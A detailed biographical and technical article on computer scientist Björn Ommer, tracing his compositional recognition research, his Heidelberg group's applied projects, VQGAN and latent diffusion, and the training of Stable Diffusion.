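# Björn Ommer: career, research group and major works

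## Studies in Bonn and Zurich and research at Berkeley, to 2009

Björn Ommer is a German computer scientist and a full professor at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), where he heads the Computer Vision & Learning Group (CompVis). He is best known for Stable Diffusion, a 2022 program that generates images from text descriptions. As a student and postdoctoral researcher, he mostly worked on the reverse task of naming what an image shows.

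Computer vision is the field of building programs that interpret images and video. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness, and those numbers don't mark where a bicycle ends and the wall behind it begins. Two photographs of bicycles may share almost no pixel values. A recognition program takes the grid and returns a label such as "bicycle", sometimes with a position, while a generating program takes a label or a whole sentence and returns a grid. In LMU's profile *Between art and ai* (2022), Ommer described generation as the reverse of recognition. He no longer tells the computer to find a person in a database but says "Show me a person who is this many years old". He called this request much harder but useful, because the answer lets researchers see what the machine has and hasn't understood.

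Programs of both kinds now mostly use neural networks. A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training a network means giving it examples and adjusting the weights to bring its output closer to the desired one. Ommer did his doctoral work before large networks became dominant in his field, and he and his colleagues designed by hand much of what a network now learns.

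### Education

Ommer studied computer science at the University of Bonn, with physics as a minor. According to his short CV at Heidelberg University, his diploma thesis (roughly a master's thesis) dealt with visual grouping and drew on perceptual organisation and compositionality. Perceptual organisation is the psychologists' term for the rules by which people see separate marks as belonging together, for instance because they are close together or lie along one smooth line. Compositionality is the idea that an object can be recognised from simpler parts and the relations between them.

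At ETH Zurich, Ommer joined Joachim M. Buhmann's Pattern Analysis and Machine Learning Group. He completed his doctorate in 2007 with a thesis called "Learning the Compositional Nature of Objects for Visual Recognition". It won the ETH Medal and came out as a book, *Seeing the Objects Behind the Parts*, in 2008. According to his biography on the Computer Vision & Learning Group's page *Prof. Dr. Björn Ommer*, he then held a postdoctoral position in Jitendra Malik's Computer Vision Group at the University of California, Berkeley.

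### From patches to a bicycle

Around 2005 many researchers tried to recognise objects by collecting small, highly distinctive image fragments, often thousands for a single category. A fragment showing a particular headlight is good evidence for a car, but only for cars with that headlight. Templates for whole objects also work poorly, because members of a category differ too much in their overall appearance. Ommer and Buhmann took an approach between these two, using a small set of generic parts shared by all categories and distinguishing the categories by how the parts combine.

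The mathematician Stuart Geman and his colleagues had worked out the idea of compositionality in the 1990s, and Geman and Ya Jin had built a compositional reader for licence plates. But Jin and Geman had set up its structure by hand, and they described learning such a structure as the hard problem still to be solved. Ommer's dissertation took on that problem. In *Learning the Compositional Nature of Visual Objects*, published in 2007, Ommer and Buhmann trained their program on images labelled only by category, with no outline of the object or mark of where it was.

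Suppose the program has trained on pictures labelled "bicycle", "bus", "dog" and so on, and now receives a new photograph of a bicycle leaning against a brick wall.

The program first runs a standard routine that finds corners and other spots where the brightness changes sharply. Some of these spots lie on the tyres, spokes and saddle, others on the bricks. Around each spot, the program cuts out a square of 20 by 20 pixels and divides it into quarters. It tallies the strength and direction of the edges in each quarter, using four bins for each, and the colours in the whole square, using eight bins. That makes 40 numbers per square (16 for edge strength, 16 for edge direction, 8 for colour). This deliberately discards the exact layout of the pixels, so that a tyre edge slightly higher in the square gives almost the same 40 numbers.

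The program then compares the new patch with a codebook of 200 typical kinds of patch, which a clustering routine produced during training from the patches of all categories. It gives each kind a weight proportional to exp(−*d*), where *d* is the squared distance between the patch's list of 40 numbers and the kind's. The weights add up to one. A piece of tyre may come out as mostly one kind of dark curved edge with a little of another. Categories share these kinds, so the same curved edge can appear on bicycles, buses and coffee cups.

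To group the patches, the program picks some at random, joins each with its neighbours within about 30 pixels, and averages the weights in each group. The result is a composition, which is again a list of 200 numbers. One composition might cover a stretch of rim with spokes, another the saddle and its post, and a third only brick. Because a composition is an average, a missing or garbled patch changes it little.

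The program has to learn which compositions matter, since brick, for example, doesn't help it find bicycles. Ommer and Buhmann split the training pictures of a category into two halves. They trained a classifier to distinguish compositions in the first half from a random sample from all other categories, and used it to score the compositions in the second half. Then they swapped the halves, and kept the better-scoring 50 per cent of the compositions. A poster behind one bicycle may look like strong evidence in its own half, but it is unlikely to appear in the other.

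Finally the program estimates the centre of the object from the positions of the compositions and adds up the evidence for each category. In words, the formula is:

score(category) = log P(category | all compositions mixed together) + Σ log P(category | one composition and its offset from the centre) + Σ log P(category | two compositions and the displacement between them)

Each P is a probability from a trained classifier. The first term covers the general context of the scene. The second is larger when a piece of rim lies low and to one side of the centre, where bicycles have their rims. The third is larger when there are suitable pairs, such as two rims a wheelbase apart, which Ommer and Buhmann called compositions of compositions. Searching for pairs takes a lot of computation, so the program first ranks the categories without the third term, then searches for pairs only for the ten most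 likely. It chooses the category with the highest total.

The program learns to group parts without being told what a wheel is, and its groupings need not match anything with a name. Ommer and Buhmann showed some of these groupings in *Learning Compositional Categorization Models*, an earlier version from 2006. One combined the triangular shapes of aircraft rudders and schooners, and another combined boat sails and butterfly wings. A third seemed to represent feet, whether of chairs, pianos or insects.

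### How well it worked

Ommer and Buhmann's *Object Categorization by Compositional Graphical Models* (2005) reported a first test on only four categories from a California Institute of Technology image collection: cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. The program classified 82.5 per cent of the test images correctly using single patches alone, and 91.7 per cent using compositions and a model of shape. Most of the remaining errors were cars, because the corner-finding routine detects little on smooth bodywork. Without the cars, the program classified 94.4 per cent correctly, against 93.0 per cent for a rival system by Rob Fergus, Pietro Perona and Andrew Zisserman.

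Caltech-101 was a much harder collection, with 101 categories and a background class, about 30 to 800 images in each, and images ranging from cluttered photographs to line drawings. Random guessing scores below 1 per cent. The usual test allowed 30 training images per category and averaged the share of correct answers over the categories. The fullest results are in the journal version, *Learning the Compositional Nature of Visual Object Categories for Recognition* (Ommer and Buhmann, 2010), which appeared online in January 2009. Ommer and Buhmann tested their system piece by piece and compared it with competing methods. Jim Mutch and David Lowe used sparse local features modelled loosely on the visual cortex, and Kristen Grauman and Trevor Darrell used a fast way of matching whole sets of features. Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce divided the image into a fixed grid and described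 each cell separately. Hao Zhang, Alexander Berg, Michael Maire and Jitendra Malik compared each new image with the training images most similar to it.

| Method on Caltech-101, 30 training images per category | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Patches only, no groupings | 35.3 |
| The same patches in a fixed 5 × 5 grid | 50.9 |
| Compositions without scene context | 54.2 |
| Full compositional model, one image scale | 58.8 |
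| Full model, three scales, codebook of 300 | 61.3 |
| Mutch and Lowe | 56 |
| Grauman and Darrell | 58.2 |
| Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce | 64.6 |
| Zhang, Berg, Maire and Malik | 66.2 |

The program was competitive but did not lead. Ommer and Buhmann explained this by noting that objects in Caltech-101 tend to appear in similar places in the frame, which suits a fixed grid. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a grid they built from their own patches scored 8 points below the compositional model. Compositions were therefore the better way to combine the same patches, and some of the rivals' lead probably came from better features or classifiers. By then an extended version of the grid method had reached about 80 per cent, a gain Ommer and Buhmann attributed mainly to its features. In a preliminary trial on the larger Caltech-256, with five training images per category, their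 model got 12 per cent correct and the grid method roughly 18.

The journal version added a test on more ordinary photographs, from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge of 2006, an annual competition with ten object categories that year. The program also had to draw a box around the object. Its boxes for buses were better than those of every competition entry, and its boxes for bicycles, dogs and horses were well within the range of the entries, most of which had been trained on images with the objects already boxed. People were its worst category. When choosing among all ten labels, it was right 46.3 per cent of the time and mislabelled 22 per cent of the cows as sheep.

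In one experiment, Ommer and Buhmann ran the model's probabilities backwards, from a category to an image. Given the words "grand piano" and a centre point, the program selected suitable compositions for each place on a grid and pasted in the training patches they came from. Ommer and Buhmann called the results image puzzles. Given the label and a single fragment of an elephant, the program filled in a rough remainder. It could only rearrange existing patches, not produce new pixels. The purpose was to check what the recogniser had learned, and Ommer described much the same use of image generation to LMU fifteen years later.

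Within a few years, deep neural networks, which have many layers, replaced hand-designed pipelines of this sort. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Such networks also work up from edges to parts to objects, but training sets the weights of every layer, including the first, where Ommer and Buhmann had fixed the patch size, the bins and the edge tallies by hand.

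### Berkeley and the problem of size

Some of Ommer's work from the Berkeley years continued his research from Zurich. In *Seeing the Objects Behind the Dots*, Ommer, Mader and Buhmann applied compositions to video from a moving, zooming camera. They grouped flickering interest points into compositions, tracked these from frame to frame, and sorted them into objects by their motion. The positions and movements of the points were enough to recognise the objects, without information about how their surfaces looked.

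With Malik he turned to the problem of detecting objects whose size in the image is unknown. The common approach was brute force, sliding a window over the whole image at many sizes and running a classifier each time. The main alternative was Hough voting, in which each local feature votes for where the centre of the object should be, and the program looks for places where votes pile up. But to vote for a single point, a feature needs an estimate of the object's size, which is hard to get from a small piece of outline. A short stretch of a mug's outline, for example, looks much the same whether the mug is large or small in the picture.

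Ommer and Malik (2009), in *Multi-Scale Object Detection by Clustering Lines*, stopped asking for that estimate. Their program samples points along the outlines in an image and matches each to a similar point in a training image, where the offset from the object's centre is known. If the object is twice as big, its centre is twice as far away:

centre = position of the point + size × offset

Because the size is unknown, this equation describes a straight line in three dimensions, two for position and one for size. All the lines from one mug should pass close to a single point, which gives the mug's centre and size, while lines from the background mostly go elsewhere. The program measures how close each pair of lines comes and merges the closest into clusters. It stops merging at a fixed threshold, the overlap at which two boxes would count as the same object, so the number of objects doesn't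 have to be set beforehand.

Ommer and Malik tested the method on the ETHZ shape collection, 255 images of apple logos, bottles, giraffes, mugs and swans in widely varying sizes. At a rate of one false alarm per image, it found 78.6 per cent of the objects on average, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Hough voting of Vittorio Ferrari, Frédéric Jurie and Cordelia Schmid. Only part of this 25-point gain came from the use of lines, because a separate classifier ranked the candidates. When Ommer and Malik ranked them by the weights of the votes instead, the figure for giraffes fell from 80.9 to 36.2 per cent and the average fell to 63.0 per cent, still nearly ten points above the earlier Hough voting.

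The saving in computation was larger. A sliding window had to examine about 10,000 positions and sizes per image, while line clustering examined about 20 candidates, which made the search between a hundred and a thousand times faster. After a final check of the candidates in both cases, line clustering found about one and a half percentage points fewer of the objects. A competing system that Malik had built with Subhransu Maji found 91.9 per cent of the objects after its own final check, against 87.2 per cent for line clustering, at 0.3 false alarms per image, but it had trained on twice as many images. The paper appeared in the autumn of 2009, when Ommer's postdoctoral years were nearly over, and he accepted a professorship at Heidelberg that same year.

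## The Heidelberg group and its move to Munich, 2009 to 2021

At Heidelberg University, Ommer was a full professor of scientific computing in the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science. He also belonged to the Department of Philosophy, according to a profile by ZKM, the centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. He was a director of the Heidelberg Collaboratory for Image Processing (HCI), where his group was based, and co-directed the Interdisciplinary Center for Scientific Computing (IWR).

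The group publishes its code and project pages under the name CompVis, short for computer vision. According to its home page, the name covers both the Computer Vision Group at Heidelberg and its continuation in Munich. The group's output grew towards the end of the Heidelberg years. Heidelberg University lists six of its papers for 2019 at CVPR and ICCV, two of the main conferences in the field, and nine for 2021.

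In much of this work, the group tried to reduce how much data people have to label before a network can learn. Ommer told LMU that training with labels was like saying "airplane" to a small child every time one appears in the sky. He wanted the computer to work out for itself what an airplane is. Two projects outside computer science illustrate this approach.

### Measuring movement after a stroke

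Neuroscientists testing stroke treatments need to measure how clumsy a rat's movements are after a stroke, for example when it reaches through a slit for a sugar pellet, as it has learned to do. An expert can score the videos by hand, or a program can track points on the paw after someone has marked them in many frames. Marking is slow, and the person doing it has to decide beforehand which points matter.

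Brattoli, Büchler and colleagues (2020) analysed behaviour without markers in *Unsupervised Behaviour Analysis and Magnification (uBAM) using Deep Learning*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Ommer's group wrote the software, and neuroscientists in Zurich ran the experiments. Ommer usually says these partners were from ETH Zurich, though most listed the University of Zurich or its hospitals as their affiliation.

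The network trains on short clips, eight frames long for a grasping rat and 27 for a walking person. Half the clips have their frames shuffled, and the network learns to classify each clip as intact or shuffled. Appearance doesn't help, because all the frames in a clip show the same animal with the same fur, so the network has to learn postures and their normal order. It then represents the movement in each clip as a list of numbers.

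Brattoli and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on about 1,000 clips from before the stroke and 1,000 from two days after it. They ran it on some 90,000 other clips and calculated what share of each day's grasps looked healthy. The results had a correlation of 0.933 with experts' scores on a standard scale, compared with 0.820 for JAABA and 0.695 for DeepLabCut, two established programs. For DeepLabCut, the team had chosen 14 points on the paw and marked them in each of 1,500 frames. Another choice of points might have improved its result, but marking more frames helped only a little.

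The study compared four treatments in 36 rats. Some rats received pulses of light that activated the undamaged motor pathway, with or without later training. Their movements returned to about 70 per cent similarity with those before the stroke. Rats that had only training, or no treatment, stayed below 35 per cent similarity both to their healthy movements and to their movements just after the stroke. These rats had apparently found another way of grasping instead of recovering the old one. The measured recovery correlated with the number of new nerve fibres near the injury (about 0.7), which the neuroscientists counted after the rats died.

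The team also filmed people on a treadmill: 14 patients with multiple sclerosis, 18 with hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) and 9 healthy volunteers. The program separated patients from volunteers with 90 per cent accuracy, plus or minus nine percentage points depending on who was in the test set. The result is promising, but the trial had too few volunteers to show that the program can be used for diagnosis.

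A second network showed doctors what was wrong with a movement. It was an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. This one had two encoders, one for posture and one for appearance, so that the posture could change while the person stayed the same. The program exaggerated the patient's difference from healthy people:

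magnified posture = healthy posture + 2.5 × (patient's posture − healthy posture)

The healthy posture is an average of the closest matches in videos of healthy subjects. The decoder then draws the patient in the magnified posture, so a slightly short step becomes obviously short. Above a magnification factor of 4, the pictures stopped looking like real bodies. A separate classifier flagged 5.7 per cent of the impaired subjects' postures as abnormal before magnification and 11.7 per cent after. For healthy subjects the share stayed at about 2 per cent, so the increase among impaired subjects wasn't simply an artefact of the magnification.

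### Cuneiform and art

Archaeologists have found more than 500,000 clay tablets with cuneiform writing, and scholars have thoroughly studied only a third of them. *Deep learning of cuneiform sign detection with weak supervision using transliteration alignment* (Dencker, Klinkisch and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to find and name individual signs in photographs of tablets. The program was meant to help experts read the tablets, not to translate them automatically. Stefan Maul, a co-author, is an Assyriologist at Heidelberg.

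Training such a program normally takes many thousands of signs with boxes drawn around them by experts. Few such boxes existed, but there were plenty of transliterations, in which a scholar has written out a tablet sign by sign in Latin script. A transliteration gives the order of the signs but not their positions on the clay. Dencker and colleagues recovered the positions in rounds:

1. A network finds the lines of writing in the photograph. The program spreads the transliterated signs along these lines, using a typical width for each sign.
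2. A detector trains on the resulting boxes.
3. The detector searches the same photographs. The program keeps the detections that agree with the transliteration, fills the gaps with new guesses and returns to step 2.

Fewer than 12 per cent of the first boxes were correct. A detector could still learn from them, because correct examples of a sign resemble one another and the mistakes mostly don't. It scored 20.7 for mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more signs and raises fewer false alarms. The score rose to 45.3 after the second round but didn't improve in the third, because small errors in the boxes' positions had begun to add up. Dencker and colleagues then added 745 boxes drawn by hand, and over three more rounds the score rose to 63.2.

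They had 4,663 hand-drawn boxes in all. Using all of these boxes along with the transliterations, the method reached 65.6, nearly twice the 33.9 reached by a detector trained on the boxes alone. The training set covered 1,745 tablets from the Neo-Assyrian period, about 900 to 600 BCE, and 186 of the roughly 900 known signs. The detector was still weak on some rare signs and on photographs taken at unusual angles.

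In art history, the group built search tools for large collections. Ommer told LMU that one project brought together 500 years of art and used the same algorithms that the group applied to Banksy's street art. The group also worked on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in a given artist's style. Heidelberg University lists a 2018 paper on style transfer by Artsiom Sanakoyeu, Dmytro Kotovenko, Sabine Lang and Ommer.

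### Esser, Rombach and Blattmann

Three doctoral researchers, Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, became central to the group's work on image generation. Esser was publishing with Ommer by 2018, when they and Ekaterina Sutter presented a network that handled a figure's shape and appearance separately. Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg from 2013 to 2020 and began his doctorate under Ommer in 2020, according to his speaker biography for SIGGRAPH Asia, a computer graphics conference. Blattmann's 2021 papers with the group were mostly about video.

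Esser and Rombach first worked together on explaining other people's networks. A trained network turns an image into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer translated these lists into separate factors representing recognisable concepts. They used an invertible network, whose steps can all be reversed exactly, so the translation lost no information. A user could change one factor, translate the result back and see how the original model's output changed.

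A recognition network also ignores much of the information in an image, such as a dog's exact position when it only has to name the animal. Rombach, Esser and Ommer studied these invariances in *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), again with invertible networks. Later that year they used an invertible network to connect two models already trained by others. CompVis explained that, with the cost of computing rising, researchers should find ways to reuse existing large models.

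These projects had led Esser and Rombach to a two-stage method. One network turns images into compact codes, and a second learns the patterns among the codes. In December 2020 they used it to generate large images.

### VQGAN

In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer set out to generate images with the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other, which lets it relate distant elements, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs. Earlier transformers that worked directly on pixels had mostly produced images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller.

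Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, need much less computation because each step processes only a small area of the image. They are good at texture and edges but poor at making the left side of a face match the right. Esser and colleagues used each type of network for what it did well. A convolutional autoencoder, which they named VQGAN, handles local detail, and a transformer arranges the parts.

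#### From 65,536 pixels to 256 codes

The encoder halves the width and height of a 256 by 256 pixel photograph four times, leaving a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell holds a list of 256 numbers. A cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its numbers also carry information from the rest of the picture.

VQGAN then compares each cell with a codebook, usually of 1,024 entries, each of them also a list of 256 numbers. It replaces the cell's list with the nearest entry:

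code for a cell = the *k* for which the distance ‖cell − entry *k*‖ is smallest

The squirrel photograph is now encoded as 256 whole numbers. One number might stand for a kind of fur and another for a kind of bark, though nobody assigns these meanings. The photograph began as 196,608 colour values of one byte each. Each code is a choice among 1,024 entries and takes ten bits, so all the codes fit into 320 bytes, about a six-hundredth of the original size. Comparing every code with every other takes 65,536 comparisons, while comparing every pixel with every other would take 4.3 billion. To reconstruct the picture, the decoder looks up the 256 entries and doubles the grid's width and height four times.

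#### Training the autoencoder

The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together. Picking the nearest entry causes a difficulty, because a tiny change in a cell usually leaves the choice unchanged and so gives the encoder no hint about how to improve. Esser and colleagues used a known trick: they passed the decoder's corrections straight back to the encoder as if the replacement had not happened. Training then minimises a total of four terms:

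total = reconstruction error + ‖sg[*E*(*x*)] − *z*‖² + ‖sg[*z*] − *E*(*x*)‖² + λ × adversarial term

Here *x* is the image, *E*(*x*) is the encoder's output and *z* is the set of codebook entries chosen for it. The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The second term therefore moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the entries.

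An earlier autoencoder with a codebook, the VQVAE of Aäron van den Oord, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, measured the reconstruction error pixel by pixel. At high compression this produces blurry pictures, because the compressed code doesn't store details such as the position of every hair, and the decoder minimizes its error by giving each pixel an average of the likely values. VQGAN instead uses a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a recognition network extracts from the original and the copy.

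The adversarial term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which gave VQGAN the second half of its name. A further network, the discriminator, looks at patches of images and estimates the probability *D* that they come from a real photograph and not from the decoder. With *x̂* for the rebuilt image, the term is:

log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*x̂*))

The discriminator is trained to increase the adversarial term, and the autoencoder to decrease it. Misplaced hairs in an image of fur add little to the decoder's loss as long as the result still looks like fur, but the discriminator can easily detect a smooth brown blur. The weight λ balances the reconstruction error and the adversarial term by comparing the sizes of their gradients at the decoder's last layer. Esser and colleagues advised leaving out the adversarial term for at least the first pass through the training images.

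#### Predicting the codes

Once the autoencoder works, the transformer learns which codes go together. It has the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and treats codes as GPT-2 treats pieces of words. It reads the grid row by row from the top left and estimates the probability of each code from those before it:

P(image) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₂₅₆ | *s*₁, …, *s*₂₅₅)

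To make a new image, the program uses these probabilities to draw 256 codes at random, one at a time, with each draw depending on the codes already drawn. At each step it usually draws from only the 100 most likely codes. The decoder then turns the finished grid into a picture. Esser and colleagues also tried filling the grid in other orders, including spirals, but going row by row gave the best predictions.

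A user can steer the result by putting extra codes in front of the sequence. For a picture of a goldfinch, the user adds one code for that category. For a landscape, the user can add a map showing where the sky, water and trees should go, which a second VQGAN has turned into codes. For larger pictures, the transformer works through the grid with a sliding window of 16 by 16 codes, which allowed Esser and colleagues to produce landscapes of more than a million pixels.

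"Taming Transformers" describes VQGAN's codebook as a set of visual parts and the transformer as a model of their composition, and cites Ommer and Buhmann's 2007 paper for the idea. Ommer's early program also had a codebook and a model of how its entries combine, but it could only make its image puzzles by pasting in stored patches. VQGAN learns every codebook entry during training, and its decoder generates new pixels.

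#### Results

Esser and colleagues first tested how much to compress images. They kept the sequence at 256 codes and varied the area each code covered. When each code covered 8 by 8 pixels, some of the faces the model generated had half a beard. At 16 by 16 pixels, the faces were coherent. With larger areas, the autoencoder itself began to distort faces, although it still reconstructed landscapes acceptably at 32 by 32 pixels.

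The usual measure of image quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. On ImageNet photographs, VQGAN's FID was 15.8 in the revised version of the paper. VQVAE-2, the earlier leader among models that predict codes one after another, had about 31 with roughly ten times as many parameters. BigGAN-deep, a purely adversarial model, had 6.8. VQGAN beat that, with 5.2, only when a classifier selected the best 5% of its images. By then a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, had reached 4.6 with a classifier guiding it. On faces, VQGAN scored 9.6 and the specialised StyleGAN2 scored 3.8. VQGAN's advantage was that one method could handle faces, landscapes, categories and layouts.

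The face experiments also exposed a weakness in FID, since a model can improve its score by copying training images. When Esser and colleagues deliberately trained a model for too long, it began to reproduce faces from its training set, and its FID improved from 9.6 to 2.7.

The autoencoder mattered more in the long run than these rankings. It rebuilt ImageNet photographs with an FID of 5.0, using a 16 by 16 grid of codes and a codebook of 16,384 entries. The autoencoder in OpenAI's first DALL-E, a text-to-image model announced in January 2021, scored 32.0 with four times as many codes per image. Esser and colleagues used modest equipment by the standards of large companies. Most of their transformers could train on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and the largest ImageNet model took 46 days on a single, more powerful card.

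VQGAN used only 973 of the 16,384 entries in its larger codebook. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) addressed this problem and reported a codebook of 100,000 entries with 99 per cent in use. More recent codebook research includes *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026), which varies the size of the codebook.

In 2021 the group extended the method and began working on video. Rombach, Esser and Ommer used transformers to show a scene from a new viewpoint without building a 3D model. Blattmann, with Timo Milbich, Michael Dorkenwald and Ommer, made still images move in response to a user's "poke". In August, Esser, Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer published ImageBART, which combined the prediction of codes with a form of diffusion.

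### The move to Munich

In autumn 2021 Ommer moved to LMU to take up a new Chair of AI for Computer Vision and Digital Humanities/the Arts. The chair belongs to two faculties, one for history and the arts and the other for mathematics, computer science and statistics. In Munich he worked with art historians and the Institute of Assyriology, continuing the group's two main interests in the humanities.

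The research group moved with Ommer, as did Rombach, who was partway through his doctorate. The group was at first called the Machine Vision & Learning Group and later became the Computer Vision & Learning Group.

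## Latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion and the people who built them

In December 2021 Ommer's group published the method behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Esser and Ommer. The method kept VQGAN's two-stage plan but replaced the transformer in the second stage with a diffusion model.

### Why diffusion on pixels was expensive

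A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and so can turn pure noise into an image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. In training, the program takes a real photograph and adds random noise to it. A little noise makes the picture grainy, and a lot makes it look like the screen of an untuned television. The noisy version at step *t* is:

*x*ₜ = *α*ₜ × *x* + *σ*ₜ × *ε*

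Here *x* is the photograph and *ε* is the noise. As *t* rises from 1 to 1,000, *α*ₜ shrinks and *σ*ₜ grows relative to it, until almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Because the program added the noise, it can check the estimate without labels.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of the estimated noise, and these two steps repeat, typically between 50 and 250 times.

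Each repetition runs a large network over the whole image. Rombach and colleagues noted that training the most powerful pixel-based models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Generating 50,000 images took about five days on the newer A100. Much of this computation went into details that people can't see. Training can give such details little weight, but the network still has to process every pixel at every step.

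### How latent diffusion works

Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to discard detail that people can't see, and then ran diffusion in its latent space, the space of compressed codes. They trained the autoencoder much like VQGAN's, with a perceptual loss and a discriminator, and then froze it. The same autoencoder can serve many diffusion models.

In Stable Diffusion, the encoder reduces the width and height of an image by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers for each cell of the resulting grid:

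512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 latent values

786,432 ÷ 16,384 = 48

The diffusion model therefore works on 48 times fewer numbers. The speedup is smaller, because a network's running time also depends on its design. When Rombach and colleagues tested models that fill in missing parts of a picture, compression by a factor of 16 made the models at least 2.7 times faster.

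VQGAN had to compress images more heavily than latent diffusion to limit the computation its transformer needed. The denoising network in latent diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, mostly using convolutions. The computation a U-Net needs grows more slowly with the size of the grid than a transformer's does, so the autoencoder can keep more detail.

#### The training loss

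For each training image *x* with caption *y*, the encoder produces the latent code *z*. The program adds noise to *z* in the same way as above, and training minimises:

*L* = E[ ‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *τ*_θ(*y*))‖² ]

- *ε* is the noise the program added, and *z*ₜ is the noisy code at step *t*.
- *τ*_θ(*y*) is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into lists of numbers.
- *ε*_θ is the U-Net, whose output is its estimate of the noise. The θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
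- E is the average over images with their captions, random noise and randomly chosen steps.

The loss is the average squared difference between the real noise and the estimate. In the 2021 paper, the text encoder was trained together with the U-Net. Stable Diffusion instead uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

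#### Bringing in the text

The caption reaches the U-Net through cross-attention, a mechanism borrowed from transformers:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*

If the caption is "a fox in the snow", the network computes a query, a list of *d* numbers, for every place in the image grid. For every word it computes a key, also of *d* numbers, and a value. It multiplies each query with each key to measure how well they match, and the softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one. For each place, the network then adds up the words' values, multiplied by their weights. A place near the bottom might receive mostly the value for "snow", and one in the middle mostly the value for "fox". The U-Net repeats this in several layers and at every denoising step, so the words can influence both the layout and the details.

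Rombach and colleagues used the same mechanism for category labels and for layouts of labelled boxes, changing only the encoder for the input.

Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the effect of the text, using a technique by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans called classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net estimates the noise once with the caption and once without it, and the program combines the two:

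guided estimate = estimate without text + *s* × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

The group's software for magnifying patients' movements had applied the same arithmetic to postures. Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale, *s*, is 7.5. After the last step, the decoder turns the code into a picture in a single pass.

### How much to compress

Rombach and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet, each for two million steps on one A100. The models differed mainly in how much they compressed the images. The reconstruction scores below are FIDs for the autoencoders alone, and lower is better.

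| Reduction in width and height | Grid for a 256 × 256 image | Reconstruction FID | Training of the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256 × 256 | – | Slow |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | Slow |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | Good balance |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | Good balance |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | Good balance |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | Quality soon stopped improving |

After two million steps, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points better than the pixel model's. This is partly because the card's memory could hold 64 images per step for the factor-8 model but only 7 for the pixel model, so the factor-8 model processed about nine times as many in total. The test fairly compares what a laboratory can do with one card, but not how well the two methods learn from the same number of images.

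Factors of 4 and 8 gave the best results overall. With factor 4 and guidance, latent diffusion reached an FID of 3.60 on ImageNet, against 4.59 for ADM-G, a pixel-based model by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI. It had 400 million parameters to ADM-G's 608 million, took 271 V100 days to train instead of 962, and generated 0.4 images per second instead of 0.07.

The difference is smaller against a stronger version of the OpenAI model, which made small pictures and enlarged them with a second diffusion model. This version reached an FID of 3.85 and took 349 V100 days to train. Latent diffusion took 300 days, including 29 for its autoencoder, which is about 14 per cent less.

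Latent diffusion achieved a record-low FID of 5.11 on celebrity faces. It scored 2.95 on bedrooms, behind ADM's 1.90. The group's first large text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and scored 12.63 with guidance and 23.31 without it on a standard set of captioned photographs. OpenAI's GLIDE scored 12.24 with 6 billion parameters. Rombach and colleagues acknowledged that GANs were still faster, because they generate an image in one pass, and that the autoencoder could limit performance on tasks that require pixel-level accuracy.

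### From the paper to Stable Diffusion

The text-to-image model from the paper made pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Training a larger one required more data and far more computing power than the group had. LAION, a German non-profit, supplied the data: LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Stability AI, a London start-up founded by Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing power. Esser was by then working for Runway, which makes AI tools for video and images.

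Rombach and Esser described the training in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The model trained first on small images with English captions, then on larger ones, and finally on images that another program had rated as attractive. The last stage omitted 10 per cent of the captions so that the U-Net also learned to estimate noise without text, which guidance requires. Training took 150,000 processor-hours on 256 A100 processors, or a little over three weeks. That is about fifty times the computation used to train the ImageNet model with the FID of 3.60.

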